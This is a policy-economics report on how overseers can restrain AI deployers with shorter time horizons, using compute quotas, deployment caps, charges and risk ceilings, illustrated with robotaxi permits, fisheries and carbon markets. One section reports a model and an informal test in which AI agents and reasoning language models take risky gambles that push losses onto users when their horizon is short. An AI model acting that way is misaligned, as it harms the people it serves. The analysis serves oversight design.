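# Choosing a control instrument for an AI deployer whose time horizon differs from its overseer's

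## What does it mean to choose a control instrument for a deployer?

A control instrument is the variable that one party fixes, caps or prices to restrain another. A city that wants fewer cars in its centre can limit the number of permits, close some streets or charge for entry, and drivers will react differently to each. A regulator, board or head office faces the same choice when it wants to restrain an organisation that runs an AI system. It can act on the organisation's computing power, the scale of its deployment, the price it pays for use, how it divides its computers between tasks, or the level of danger that assessors find in its systems.

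Economists analyse such relationships with principal-agent models, in which the principal sets the terms and the agent, who often knows more about the work, decides what to do under them. Because "agent" in AI also means software that carries out tasks by itself, this report calls the principal the *overseer* and the agent the *deployer*. The overseer sets the rule, the deployer decides how much to use an AI system within it, and the control instrument is the *lever*. Choosing a lever becomes hard when the two differ in patience, with the overseer worrying about next year's harm while the deployer looks mostly at this year's gains. The deployer is then likely to *overuse* the system, meaning to use it more than the overseer would choose with the same information.

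### A cap on robotaxis

For example, in June 2026 Tesla's driverless-taxi company asked the Nevada Transportation Authority for permission to run up to 5,000 cars in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. An interim order on 27 July allowed ten (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). The order confined them to the Strip, kept passenger trips off roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour and barred airport pick-ups. Less than four weeks later, the Authority's commissioners approved the full 5,000 for the permit's first 12 months, and 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

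Here the Authority is the overseer, Tesla is the deployer and the main control is a cap on fleet size. Tesla may run fewer cars than the cap allows. It told the commissioners that 5,000 was only a maximum and that it would be "extremely happy" with 2,500 cars in Nevada by 2027, according to Engadget's *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service*. The cap does not by itself limit the miles each car drives. A company also needs the Authority's prior approval to change the service area or the conditions under which the cars may drive themselves.

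None of this shows that Tesla cares less than the Authority about next year's crashes. A difference in patience is a separate assumption, and it needs a definition.

### Two kinds of short-sightedness

A party's *discount factor* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives today to a gain or loss one period later. If the overseer's factor is 0.95 and the deployer's is 0.5, a harm of 100 next period counts as 95 now for the overseer and 50 for the deployer. The same harm two periods away counts as 25 for the deployer. The *horizon gap* is the overseer's factor minus the deployer's, which is 0.45 in this example.

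A low discount factor that stays the same from one period to the next is steady impatience. Suppose a deployer can launch a system next quarter and gain 10, or test it for longer and gain 15 the quarter after. With a steady factor of 0.5, the early launch is worth 5 today and the late one 3.75, so the deployer plans to launch early. When next quarter comes, the early launch is worth 10 and the late one 7.5. Both values have doubled, so their ranking is the same and the deployer launches early as planned.

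*Present bias*, by contrast, can make a deployer abandon its own plan. Suppose a deployer halves the value of everything later than the present but treats all later dates alike. Today the early launch is worth 5 and the late one 7.5, so it plans to wait and test. Next quarter the early launch is in the present and counts in full, at 10 against 7.5, so the deployer drops the plan. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) cites experiments in which people take immediate gratification even when the later harm is high. The paper models a decision maker of this kind, unable to bind its later choices, as a series of players who each move once and must guess what their successors will do.

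A single decision can't distinguish the present-biased deployer from the merely impatient one, since both give next period's harm a weight of 0.5. Their behavior differs only when they have to follow a plan in a later period. Commitment, the ability to bind one's own later choices, is therefore useful to the present-biased deployer but not to the impatient one, at least when no other party is involved.

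Ekeland and Lazrak also study an actual horizon gap. In their application, a government is more patient than its citizens, who by its standards save too little. The government acts as an overseer and corrects them with price instruments, namely taxes and subsidies. Applying this to companies that run AI systems is an inference, but the structure is close because saving too little and using a harmful system too much both favour the present.

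### The levers

| Lever | What the rule fixes | What it leaves to the deployer | What the overseer must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute quota | Total computing power, per period or as one budget for several | What to run and, under a budget, when to run it | How many chips the deployer uses, and for how long |
| Deployment limit | How widely or intensively the system operates, or how fast that may grow | Everything the limit does not name, and whether to use the full allowance | Units in service, places, users or miles |
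| Charge | The price of use, or of a breach | How much to use | The amount of use, or each breach |
| Required split of compute | The shares of compute that go to stated purposes | Total compute, and the projects within each share | The purpose of each computing job |
| Risk ceiling | The assessed chance of serious harm per period | The means of staying under it | The risk itself, as assessors judge it |

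Compute is the easiest of these to count. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides an AI lab's compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or serves customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, and some genuine safety research also makes models more capable. A required split is therefore harder for an overseer to enforce than a quota on the same chips.

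An overseer can limit a deployment in several ways. Rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) let the department restrict a driverless-car company's fleet size, location, speed and operating weather. The rules also require companies to report miles travelled, which an overseer needs to know if it has capped the number of cars but is concerned about how much they drive.

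A charge on use requires measuring that use, which is sometimes expensive. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, the 1974 paper behind much of the later work on this choice, the economist Weitzman gave the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby streams. It is hard to measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed a given anti-pollution technology. A price starts at a disadvantage when a pass-or-fail test is much cheaper than continuous measurement.

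The risk ceiling is the most direct control instrument and the hardest to measure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines it as a cap on monthly hazard, the chance that a catastrophe happens this month given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The hazard can't be measured directly, so third parties have to assess it. If safety research is less productive than hoped, a ceiling delays development to keep the risk under the cap, whereas a rule that fixes the split of compute keeps development on schedule and lets the risk rise.

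Even modest evidence about outcomes takes work to collect. Utah has let a company called Nolla Health use AI to prescribe acne creams. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and reviews those of the next 400 afterwards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* set the standard for loosening review at 95 percent or higher agreement between physicians and the AI, with no missed hard stops (cases the software must refuse or pass to a human). Counting patients would be easy, but measuring agreement requires doctors' time, even for acne creams, which are about the lowest-risk drugs to prescribe.

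### Limiting a decision and handing it over

An overseer could set the level of use itself and order the deployer to follow it, or it could let the deployer decide and accept the result. A limit is between the two, because the deployer still decides but has fewer options.

A limit and an order have different effects when the deployer wants less than the limit allows. If it wants only 2,500 cars on the road, a cap of 5,000 lets it stop there, while an order for 5,000 does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) prove in *Technology Speed Limits* that a regulator can do at least as well by capping an AI firm's scaling as by running the technology itself, whatever the firm privately learns. In their model, the firm learns about the technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting, and neither side can undo the scaling. The regulator sets a moving cap that matches the path it would follow if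 it ran the technology. A firm that wants to go faster stays at the cap, so the outcome is the same as under direct control. A firm that goes slower does so to keep its options open in case bad news arrives, and the regulator benefits from that caution too.

Their regulator and firm share one discount factor, and they conflict because the firm feels the harm less or captures more of the gains. Whether the result holds when their time horizons differ is an open question. There is some reason to doubt it, because an impatient firm might skip a costly early trial whose lessons would be useful only later, and skipping it for that reason doesn't help the regulator.

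An overseer can also hand over a decision temporarily. The Utah office lets a company exercise judgement during a pilot, but may end the pilot at any time and for any reason. Each agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks.

### One decision in numbers

A small example with invented figures makes the horizon gap measurable. Let x be the amount of use in one period. It brings a benefit of x − x²/2 now and a harm of 0.8x next period. Each extra unit of use adds 1 − x to the benefit, so the first uses are the most valuable, and a deployer that ignored harm would stop at x = 1. The deployer and its overseer agree on the benefit and the harm, and differ only in how much weight they give today to next period's harm.

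The overseer, with a discount factor of 0.95, counts the harm as 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 per unit. It wants use to rise until the extra benefit has fallen to that level, so 1 − x = 0.76 and x = 0.24. The deployer, with a factor of 0.5, counts the same harm as 0.40 per unit and chooses x = 0.60. In general a party with discount factor δ chooses 1 − 0.8δ. Subtracting one choice from the other gives

overuse = (0.95 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36,

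which is the horizon gap times the harm per unit. If later harm is small, even a very short-sighted deployer does little damage. If it is large, a narrow gap in patience is enough to cause trouble.

If the deployer bears only half the harm and people outside the company bear the rest, the deployer counts 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of harm per unit and chooses 0.80. This second distortion has nothing to do with time. A deployer exactly as patient as the overseer would also overuse the system if it bore half the harm, because it would count 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 per unit and choose 0.62.

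| Who chooses | Discount factor | Share of harm borne | Use chosen | Net value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 0.95 | All | 0.24 | 0.029 |
| Short-sighted deployer | 0.5 | All | 0.60 | −0.036 |
| Patient deployer, harm partly on others | 0.95 | Half | 0.62 | −0.043 |
| Short-sighted deployer, harm partly on others | 0.5 | Half | 0.80 | −0.128 |

The choices of 0.60 and 0.62 are nearly the same, so an overseer who saw only the amount of use could hardly tell which problem it had, but the two problems need different remedies. Making the deployer pay for all the harm it causes, when the harm occurs, would bring the last deployer down only from 0.80 to 0.60. The remaining 0.36 comes from impatience, which a charge due next period does not correct.

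The final column is the benefit minus the harm, with the harm weighted at 0.95. A total ban would score zero, so the overseer would prefer it to letting any of these deployers choose freely, but would prefer any level of use between zero and 0.48 to a ban.

### When the lever makes no difference

Suppose the overseer knows all these numbers, the technology doesn't change, and the decision is made only once. If each unit of use takes one unit of compute, a compute quota of 0.24 gives the overseer what it wants. So does a deployment limit of 0.24, since the deployer would like more and will deploy up to the limit.

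A charge of 0.36 per unit, payable at the time of use, achieves the same result. The deployer then weighs the benefit against 0.40 of discounted harm plus the 0.36 charge, which add up to the overseer's 0.76, so it chooses 0.24 on its own. The right charge equals the horizon gap times the harm. If the deployer bears only half the harm, the charge has to be 0.56.

The other two levers require further assumptions. If total compute is fixed at 1, a rule that reserves 76 percent for purposes other than use leaves 0.24 for use. If assessors can measure expected harm exactly, a ceiling of 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.192 on that harm also limits use to 0.24.

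Koh and Sanguanmoo write every rule as a schedule of payments that depends on how far the deployer has scaled the technology. A cap costs nothing up to the limit and an infinite amount beyond it, while a charge rises steadily. The two can lead to the same level of use because any schedule that makes 0.24 the deployer's best choice will produce 0.24. By its own reckoning, the deployer keeps a net gain of 0.115 under the cap but only 0.029 under the charge, because it pays the overseer 0.086. It will therefore lobby for the cap even where both produce the same use.

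Weitzman proved the general version for a planner and a producer, with pollution standards and pollution taxes as a leading example. He found a "formal identity" between controlling a price and controlling a quantity under complete knowledge and certainty, given the usual assumption that each extra unit adds less benefit and more cost than the last. Apart from practical matters such as law, politics and monitoring, one can then be better than the other only because of poor information or uncertainty. Weitzman did not consider an impatient producer, so the extension to a deployer with a short horizon rests on the arithmetic above and holds only under the same strict conditions.

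Those conditions fail in at least five ways.

- Technology changes: if software improvements double the use that a unit of compute supports, a quota of 0.24 allows use of 0.48, and the overseer is no better off than under a ban.
- Decisions run over several periods, so a deployer with one budget for all of them also chooses when to spend it, and an impatient one leans towards early.
- The deployer has private information about benefits or harms, which leaves the overseer to set the cap or the charge on an estimate.
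- The overseer may not know the deployer's horizon, and a charge of 0.36 that works for a discount factor of 0.5 lets a deployer with a factor of 0.3 go to 0.40, while a cap of 0.24 stops both at the same place.
- Enforcement may be weak, and since going back to 0.60 is worth 0.065 to the deployer, a cap of 0.24 holds only if the deployer expects a breach to cost more than that.

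## Do AI deployers have shorter horizons than their overseers?

A discount factor of 0.5 is an assumption about the deployer, and a real AI company could be more patient. The evidence on how patient these companies are is mostly indirect. Older research gives good reasons to think that companies in general give up later value to look better now. For AI companies, there are allegations in court and some public statements, but even a patient company may hurry because its competitors do.

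### Investors and current earnings

Many economists doubted that the stock market could make managers short-sighted. If investors price shares correctly, a manager who cancels a good long-term project lowers the share price. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* adds that even traders who hold a share very briefly gain from long-term investment, because they don't have to wait for the investment to pay off.

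Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) shows how correct prices and short-sighted managers can coexist. In its model, a manager can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount of next year's, for example by spending less on client service. Investors can't see this, but they know that managers are tempted, so they mark down whatever earnings a company reports. An honest manager would suffer the same markdown and look worse than the rest. Managers therefore inflate earnings, and their companies lose value even though investors are not fooled.

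The size of the distortion depends on the discount rate r, the fraction π of their shares that managers expect to sell at the current price, and the weight α that investors put on the latest earnings when they forecast later ones. A manager keeps borrowing from next year until one more dollar today costs

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

dollars next year. If managers never sell, π is zero and the cost is 1 + r, as it should be. Now take some invented figures: r is 5.3 percent, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.95, managers sell a tenth of their shares, and α is 0.4. The manager will then sacrifice up to $2.06 next year for $1 today. That is how someone with a discount factor of 0.49 would behave, although this manager's own factor is 0.95.

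The result covers only sacrifices that investors can't see. A new factory is visible, so managers have less reason to cancel it. Safety testing looks more likely to be cut, because outsiders can see a launch date but not how much testing came before it, though this is an inference, since Stein wrote about ordinary companies. Stein also expected weaker pressure on start-ups, whose current earnings reveal little about their future. That may protect young AI companies, unless investors judge them by something else they can rush, such as having the best model this month.

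Survey evidence suggests that companies commonly give up value to improve their reported earnings. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed finance executives at 401 firms in late 2003 for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, with a response rate of 10.4 percent. Of these executives, 78 percent said they would give up economic value for smoother earnings. To hit an earnings target, 80 percent would cut discretionary spending such as research or maintenance, and 55 percent would delay a new project even at a small loss of value.

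One question described a project with a 16 percent return at a company whose cost of capital was 12 percent. On average, the executives put the chance of taking the project at 80 percent if earnings would still match analysts' forecasts, but at 59 percent if it meant missing the forecast by ten cents a share. In the second case, the average was 51 percent at technology firms and 61 percent elsewhere.

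The stock market can't be the whole explanation, though. Executives at private firms were about as willing to delay a project as those at public ones (59 percent versus 55 percent), although only 46 of the responses came from private firms. In interviews, finance chiefs also said they were more willing to make long-run decisions when their company was comfortably on course to meet its target. These findings all rely on what executives said they would do, and most of those whom Graham and colleagues approached did not respond.

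### Bills that arrive late

The same executives cared about their own careers, and a manager who expects to leave soon has less reason to worry about later harm. Suppose a manager has a discount factor of 0.95, a 53 percent chance of still being in the job next year, and no interest in what happens after leaving. This manager would weight next year's harm at 0.95 × 0.53, or about 0.50.

Legal liability can arrive late too. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, filed on 1 June, alleges that the company learned in early 2024 that Google planned to release an updated model that spring. OpenAI then allegedly moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before Google's release and evaluated the model for one week instead of the months it needed. Eight more states sued in October, seeking civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm,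 according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No court has established the allegations, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its age-specific protections, as Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports.

If the states win, OpenAI will pay any penalty more than two years after the launch. A penalty of 100 due in two years counts as about 90 on launch day for a company with an annual discount factor of 0.95, but only 25 for one with a factor of 0.5. Delay therefore makes an impatient company much harder to deter, but it does not show that OpenAI is impatient. A patient company might have launched just as early if it thought harm was unlikely or expected to pay for only part of the harm.

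The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of future AI, then gave it only 1 to 2 percent. A present-biased deployer would act this way, making a generous plan for later and shrinking it when the time comes, but so would a company that never meant the promise or that changed its mind for good reasons.

OpenAI's changes of structure are harder to interpret. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, took on investors in 2019 with returns capped at a hundred times their investment, and removed the cap in October 2025. It is now preparing to list its shares, according to *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (Report, 2026). A listing would expose its managers to the pressure in Stein's model. Removing the cap could instead lengthen their horizon, because returns above a hundredfold would probably take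 a long time to arrive and investors now have a reason to wait for them.

### Patient companies in a race

In the earlier example, the company can launch now for 10 or test for another quarter and launch for 15. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later launch is worth 14.25 today, so the company waits. If there is a 30 percent chance that a rival launches first and takes the whole gain, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 14.25, or just under 10, so the company launches now even though its discount factor hasn't changed.

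A race can also weaken a company's reason to avoid harm. Suppose rivals would take up 47 percent of any use the company gives up, and would do equal harm with it. Holding back then prevents only 53 percent of the harm. If the company cares about harm whoever causes it, has a discount factor of 0.95, and faces harm of 0.8 per unit of use, it counts 0.95 × 0.53 × 0.8, or 0.40, per unit and chooses a use of 0.60. A deployer with a discount factor of 0.5 and no rivals would choose the same use.

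The cause of a company's short horizon matters because a limit on all companies removes a racing company's reason to hurry but doesn't make an impatient company more patient. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a common ceiling on risk would encourage companies to coordinate on safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient. It also warns that such a ceiling may give companies too little reason to do long-run safety research, because it rewards low near-term risk. The way an overseer writes a rule can therefore shorten a deployer's horizon.

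On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

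People who cared only about this year's gains would have little reason to sign, so the letter is some evidence of patience. The evidence is weak because signing is easy and commits no company to slowing down. Most signatories don't set launch dates, and a company that is ahead might welcome a pause that preserves its lead. Still, the request fits the racing explanation well, because tools that could slow everyone would help a patient company with rivals but do little for an impatient one.

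### When the operator is an AI agent

When a company leaves the decisions to an AI agent, the company is the overseer and the agent is the deployer. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that maximises its total reward over a fixed number of steps. The agent has a budget that grows with gains and shrinks with losses, and it must stop when the budget reaches zero. It cannot lose more than its budget, so any further loss falls on the people it works for.

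Their main example is an assistant whose user leaves once the user's accumulated satisfaction runs out. The assistant can give three kinds of answer. In the table, satisfaction is 10 and one step remains.

| Answer | Possible results | Average result for the user | Average result for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

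The agent picks the very detailed answer because a loss of 100 counts as only 10 to it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would change nothing. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the overseer has to reward a safe alternative instead. In this example, a bonus of more than 8 for the neutral result would make the vague answer the agent's best choice.

A longer horizon discourages gambling, because an agent that runs out of budget loses all its later rewards. When the budget is small, an agent with a short horizon takes risks, while one with a long horizon chooses the safe action even if its average reward is lower. With a large enough budget, an agent takes the action with the highest average reward. In one computed example, the agent switches from the risky action to the safe one at a horizon between 100 and 200 steps. The smaller the safe action's survival advantage, the longer the horizon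 must be before the agent switches.

The researchers also tried a simple version on five language models. Each model started with $1 and chose each round between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal chance. Going broke ends the game. Over three rounds, choosing silver every time leaves $4, while flipping gold once and then choosing silver leaves either $13 or nothing, an average of $6.50. Over ten rounds, the first plan leaves $11 and the second averages $10, so choosing silver every time is better on average.

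Three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) chose gold in a three-round game and silver in a ten-round game. Two models without reasoning chose silver in both. The reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when the prompt told them to answer quickly. This was an informal check on models that are now old, but it suggests that an agent that plans better will exploit a short horizon more.

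An overseer can set a software agent's horizon directly, but not a company's. However, planning further ahead takes more computation. As any fixed end date approaches, an agent with a small budget may also start to gamble, no matter how long its horizon was at the start. The model also assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and manages only one resource.

A horizon counted in steps gives full weight to every step before the end and none to any after it, whereas a discount factor δ gives each period less weight than the one before. The weights that δ gives to all periods, starting with the present, add up to 1/(1 − δ), so a factor of 0.95 roughly corresponds to a horizon of 20 periods and a factor of 0.5 to a horizon of 2.

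### How to measure a horizon

Stein thought short-sightedness would be difficult to test for directly, because managers are least likely to sacrifice the investments that show up most clearly in a company's accounts. The amount of use isn't enough to identify a short-sighted deployer either, since quite different deployers can choose almost the same level. It would help to see how a deployer's choice changes when the same harm moves further into the future. The table applies this test to the harm of 0.8 per unit.

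| Deployer | Use if harm comes after one period | Use if harm comes after two |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.5, bears all the harm | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Discount factor 0.95, bears half the harm | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Discount factor 0.95, rivals replace 47% of the use it gives up | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Only an impatient deployer reacts strongly to extra delay, so a researcher could ask executives how much revenue they would give up this quarter to avoid a given loss in one, four or eight quarters. If the amount fell sharply between a loss now and a loss next quarter, then levelled off, that would suggest present bias. Asking again on the assumption that all rivals must also wait would show how much of the hurry comes from competition. Records of past launch delays could show whether the executives act as they say they would.

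The overseer would have to answer the same questions, because the horizon gap depends on both parties and an elected official may look no further than the next election. No measurement of this kind appears to have been published for any AI company or its overseer. The 2003 survey comes closest, but it asked about earnings targets, not harm to other people.

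## What does a short-sighted deployer do with a compute quota?

A deployer that obeys a compute quota can still overuse its system. It can use up the allowance too soon, get more use out of each unit, or move compute to whatever brings the fastest returns. The damage depends largely on how the overseer writes the quota, including the period it covers.

### One budget for three periods

Suppose a deployer with a discount factor of 0.5 gets one unit of compute to last three periods, and ignores harm altogether. Its benefit in each period is the logarithm of the compute it uses, so every doubling of use adds the same amount. When it uses x in a period, a little more compute there is worth 1/x. The deployer does best when a little more compute has the same value today whichever period it goes to, since otherwise moving some would bring a gain. This means

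1/x₁ = 0.5/x₂ = 0.25/x₃.

The deployer uses half as much compute in each period as in the one before, so it uses 4/7 of the quota in the first period, 2/7 in the second and 1/7 in the third. A deployer with a discount factor of 0.95 would use 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 of the quota, which is close to an even split.

Front-loading matters most when harm grows faster than use. If harm equals the square of each period's use, as it might when incidents pile up faster than anyone can respond, using 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the quota over three periods causes total harm of (16 + 4 + 1)/49, or 0.43. That is 29 percent more than the 3 × 1/9, or 0.33, caused by an even split. If harm is proportional to use, front-loading doesn't change the undiscounted total, but more of the harm arrives early.

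Early use can hurt the overseer even then. In the running example, harm is proportional to use, the overseer wants use of 0.24 in each period, and the deployer would choose 0.60. Given a single quota of 0.72 for three periods, the deployer uses 0.44 in the first, 0.28 in the second and nothing in the third. The last bit of use in the first period is worth 0.60 − 0.44 = 0.16 to the deployer, while the best use in the third is worth only 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 today. The overseer's total net value is 0.035, against 0.082 under three separate quotas of 0.24. Most of the loss comes from the deployer choosing low-value uses in the first period and leaving better ones undone in the third.

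A present-biased deployer that gives half weight to everything later doesn't keep to its own plan. It plans to spend 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of its budget over three periods. When the second period arrives, it favours the present again and spends 1/3 of the original budget, which leaves 1/6. It would welcome a rule that reserved a quarter of the budget for the last period, whereas the steadily impatient deployer would give something up to avoid it.

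This assumes that compute is equally useful in every period. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. If the benefit of compute also quadrupled each period, the discounted weights on the three periods would be 1, 2 and 4, and the impatient deployer would use 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 of its quota. Its use would peak in the last period, with the same 29 percent of extra harm. The benefit may be growing more slowly than spending, which can also rise because a company raises more money. In this model, a deployer front-loads its compute only when its discount factor times the benefit's growth factor per period is less than one.

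### Saving, borrowing and expiry

Separate quotas for each period stop front-loading, as long as the deployer can't borrow from later periods' quotas. The table shows the impatient deployer from the first example, with harm equal to the square of use.

| Rule | Use in each period | Total use | Total harm against an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One budget of 1 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 1.00 | 29% higher |
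| Quotas of 1/3, no borrowing | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | Same |
| Quotas of 1/3, borrowing one for one | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 1.00 | 29% higher |
| Quotas of 1/3, repaying 1.3 for each unit borrowed | 0.45, 0.29, 0.19 | 0.93 | 3% lower |

The last rule comes from climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its quota by one ton of carbon dioxide would lose 1.3 tons from its next allowance (Godal and Klaassen 2003). That rate discourages borrowing only for a party with a discount factor above 1/1.3, or 0.77. The deployer in the table borrows anyway, but the repayments reduce its total use enough to offset the early peak. A rate of two for one would stop it from borrowing. But the overseer has to know the deployer's discount factor to choose the rate, and it must be able to collect the debt in the final period.

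Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, compared the choices of firms that could move pollution permits freely between time periods with the best outcome for society. In many cases, the firms produced and polluted too much early on, even though they were not unusually impatient.

The right to save quota has no effect on the deployer in the table, because it wants more compute now, not later. When companies want to save, yearly quotas behave much like a single budget. In the carbon-market model of *Emission impossible* (2025), firms respond to the total number of permits they expect, and the timing of permits matters only when they want to borrow and can't. If demand for compute is growing quickly, the right to save could therefore let a deployer accumulate quota and use it all at once.

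A use-it-or-lose-it rule prevents this, but it encourages waste in slow periods. Suppose a slump lowers the benefit of every unit of use by 0.36 for one period. With an expiring quota of 0.24 per period, the deployer in the running example still uses all of it, although the last bit of use is worth nothing to it. If it can save unused quota, it uses 0.12 now and 0.36 next period. The overseer's net value over the two periods is −0.030 with expiry and −0.001 with saving.

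A compromise is to let the deployer save unused quota up to a limit. The carbon market shared by California and Québec does this by capping the number of permits each participant may hold. Expiry dates also have to match. Los Angeles issued nitrogen oxide permits in two overlapping cycles, and Holland and Moore show in *When to Pollute, When to Abate* that this gave firms an incentive to delay cutting their pollution.

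### What happened with fish and carbon

If several companies share one cap, even patient ones have a reason to hurry. In many fisheries, a regulator has set a total catch for the season and closed the fishery once the boats together reached it, so any fish that one crew left in the water might go to another. By the late 1980s, thousands of boats were racing for Alaska's halibut in openings of two or three days. From 1995, under individual quotas, the season ran from 15 March to 15 November, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024).

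A longer legal season doesn't prove that boats spread out their fishing. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith tested in 2017 whether individual "catch shares" led boats to do so in 39 US fisheries. They matched each fishery with a similar one that had not switched to catch shares at the same time, then compared how the spread of the catch over the year changed in the two. On average, boats with catch shares took about a month longer to land 80 percent of the catch, Birkenbach reports in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*. The matched comparison makes this stronger evidence than the halibut dates, which could also reflect other changes in the industry.

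The season became shorter in a handful of fisheries. These tended to involve cheaper species in places where boats caught several kinds of fish, and crews may have caught the cheap fish quickly to leave time for the valuable ones. The gains in income were also less consistent. Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues studied the same 39 fisheries in *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?* and found mixed evidence that prices rose. They point out that crews free to choose their timing may fish hardest when the fish gather to spawn and are cheap to catch, so the timing a quota holder prefers may not suit anyone else.

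By analogy, if AI companies could draw on a national compute cap on a first-come, first-served basis, they would probably race to use it. Dividing the cap into company quotas would slow the race, but an impatient company could still spend most of a three-year quota in the first year, even though no rival could use that compute.

Carbon markets provide better evidence on horizons, because companies can save permits for years. Quemin and Trotignon (2019), in *Emissions trading with rolling horizons*, asked what kind of planning would explain how many permits companies saved in the European Union's market between 2008 and 2017. If companies planned with no limit on how far ahead they looked, they must have discounted the future at about 7 percent a year, but the prices of permits for later delivery implied only about 3 percent. If they looked only about 12 years ahead and made a new plan each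 year, a rate of 3 percent fits the savings equally well. The model with the 12-year horizon also tracked yearly price changes about twice as well.

Neither result is close to a discount factor of 0.5, since a discount rate of 7 percent a year corresponds to a factor of 0.93. But some companies planned much less than 12 years ahead. Power companies aimed on average to secure permits for 80 percent of the following year's expected emissions, 40 percent of the year after's, and 20 percent of the third year's.

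Doubts that the scheme would last may have contributed. Quemin and Trotignon cite a 2014 survey in which 30 percent of market participants thought the scheme would no longer exist after 2020. If a deployer with a discount factor of 0.95 sees a 30 percent chance that its quota scheme will end before next period, it will value saved compute at no more than 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.67, of its worth next period.

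The horizon can also change how well a quota works. In 2018, the EU agreed to withhold permits from auction when companies had saved too many, and to cancel some of the withheld permits later. In Quemin and Trotignon's simulations, these measures cut total emissions by 5 billion tonnes if companies planned indefinitely and by 10 billion if they used the shorter, rolling horizon. An overseer that allows saving therefore needs some idea of how far ahead deployers look to predict the effect of its rule.

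### Getting more use out of each unit

Even a perfectly timed quota weakens as software improves. In the running example, a quota of 0.24 is no better for the overseer than a ban once efficiency has doubled. At two and a half times the original efficiency, the quota allows 0.60, which is what the deployer would have chosen without a quota.

At recent rates, that would take about a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and finds that efficiency grows about 2.5 times a year. In the estimate closest to deployment, the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) explains why it helps to study models with downloadable weights. Anyone can host them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running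 them. The paper also removes the effect of cheaper hardware. A quota written in chips or dollars would weaken faster than one written in computing operations, because faster chips would loosen it too.

Estimates for training vary more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls 3- to 60-fold a year. The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works. It is a subjectively weighted average of trends among the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which it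 halves every six to eight months.

Algorithmic progress also depends on the size of the training run. One well-known estimate found a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that the gain could be only 20-fold for very small runs. At the scale of 2023's large models, the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale). A limit on large training runs would therefore weaken much faster than a limit on small ones, and might do so in jumps.

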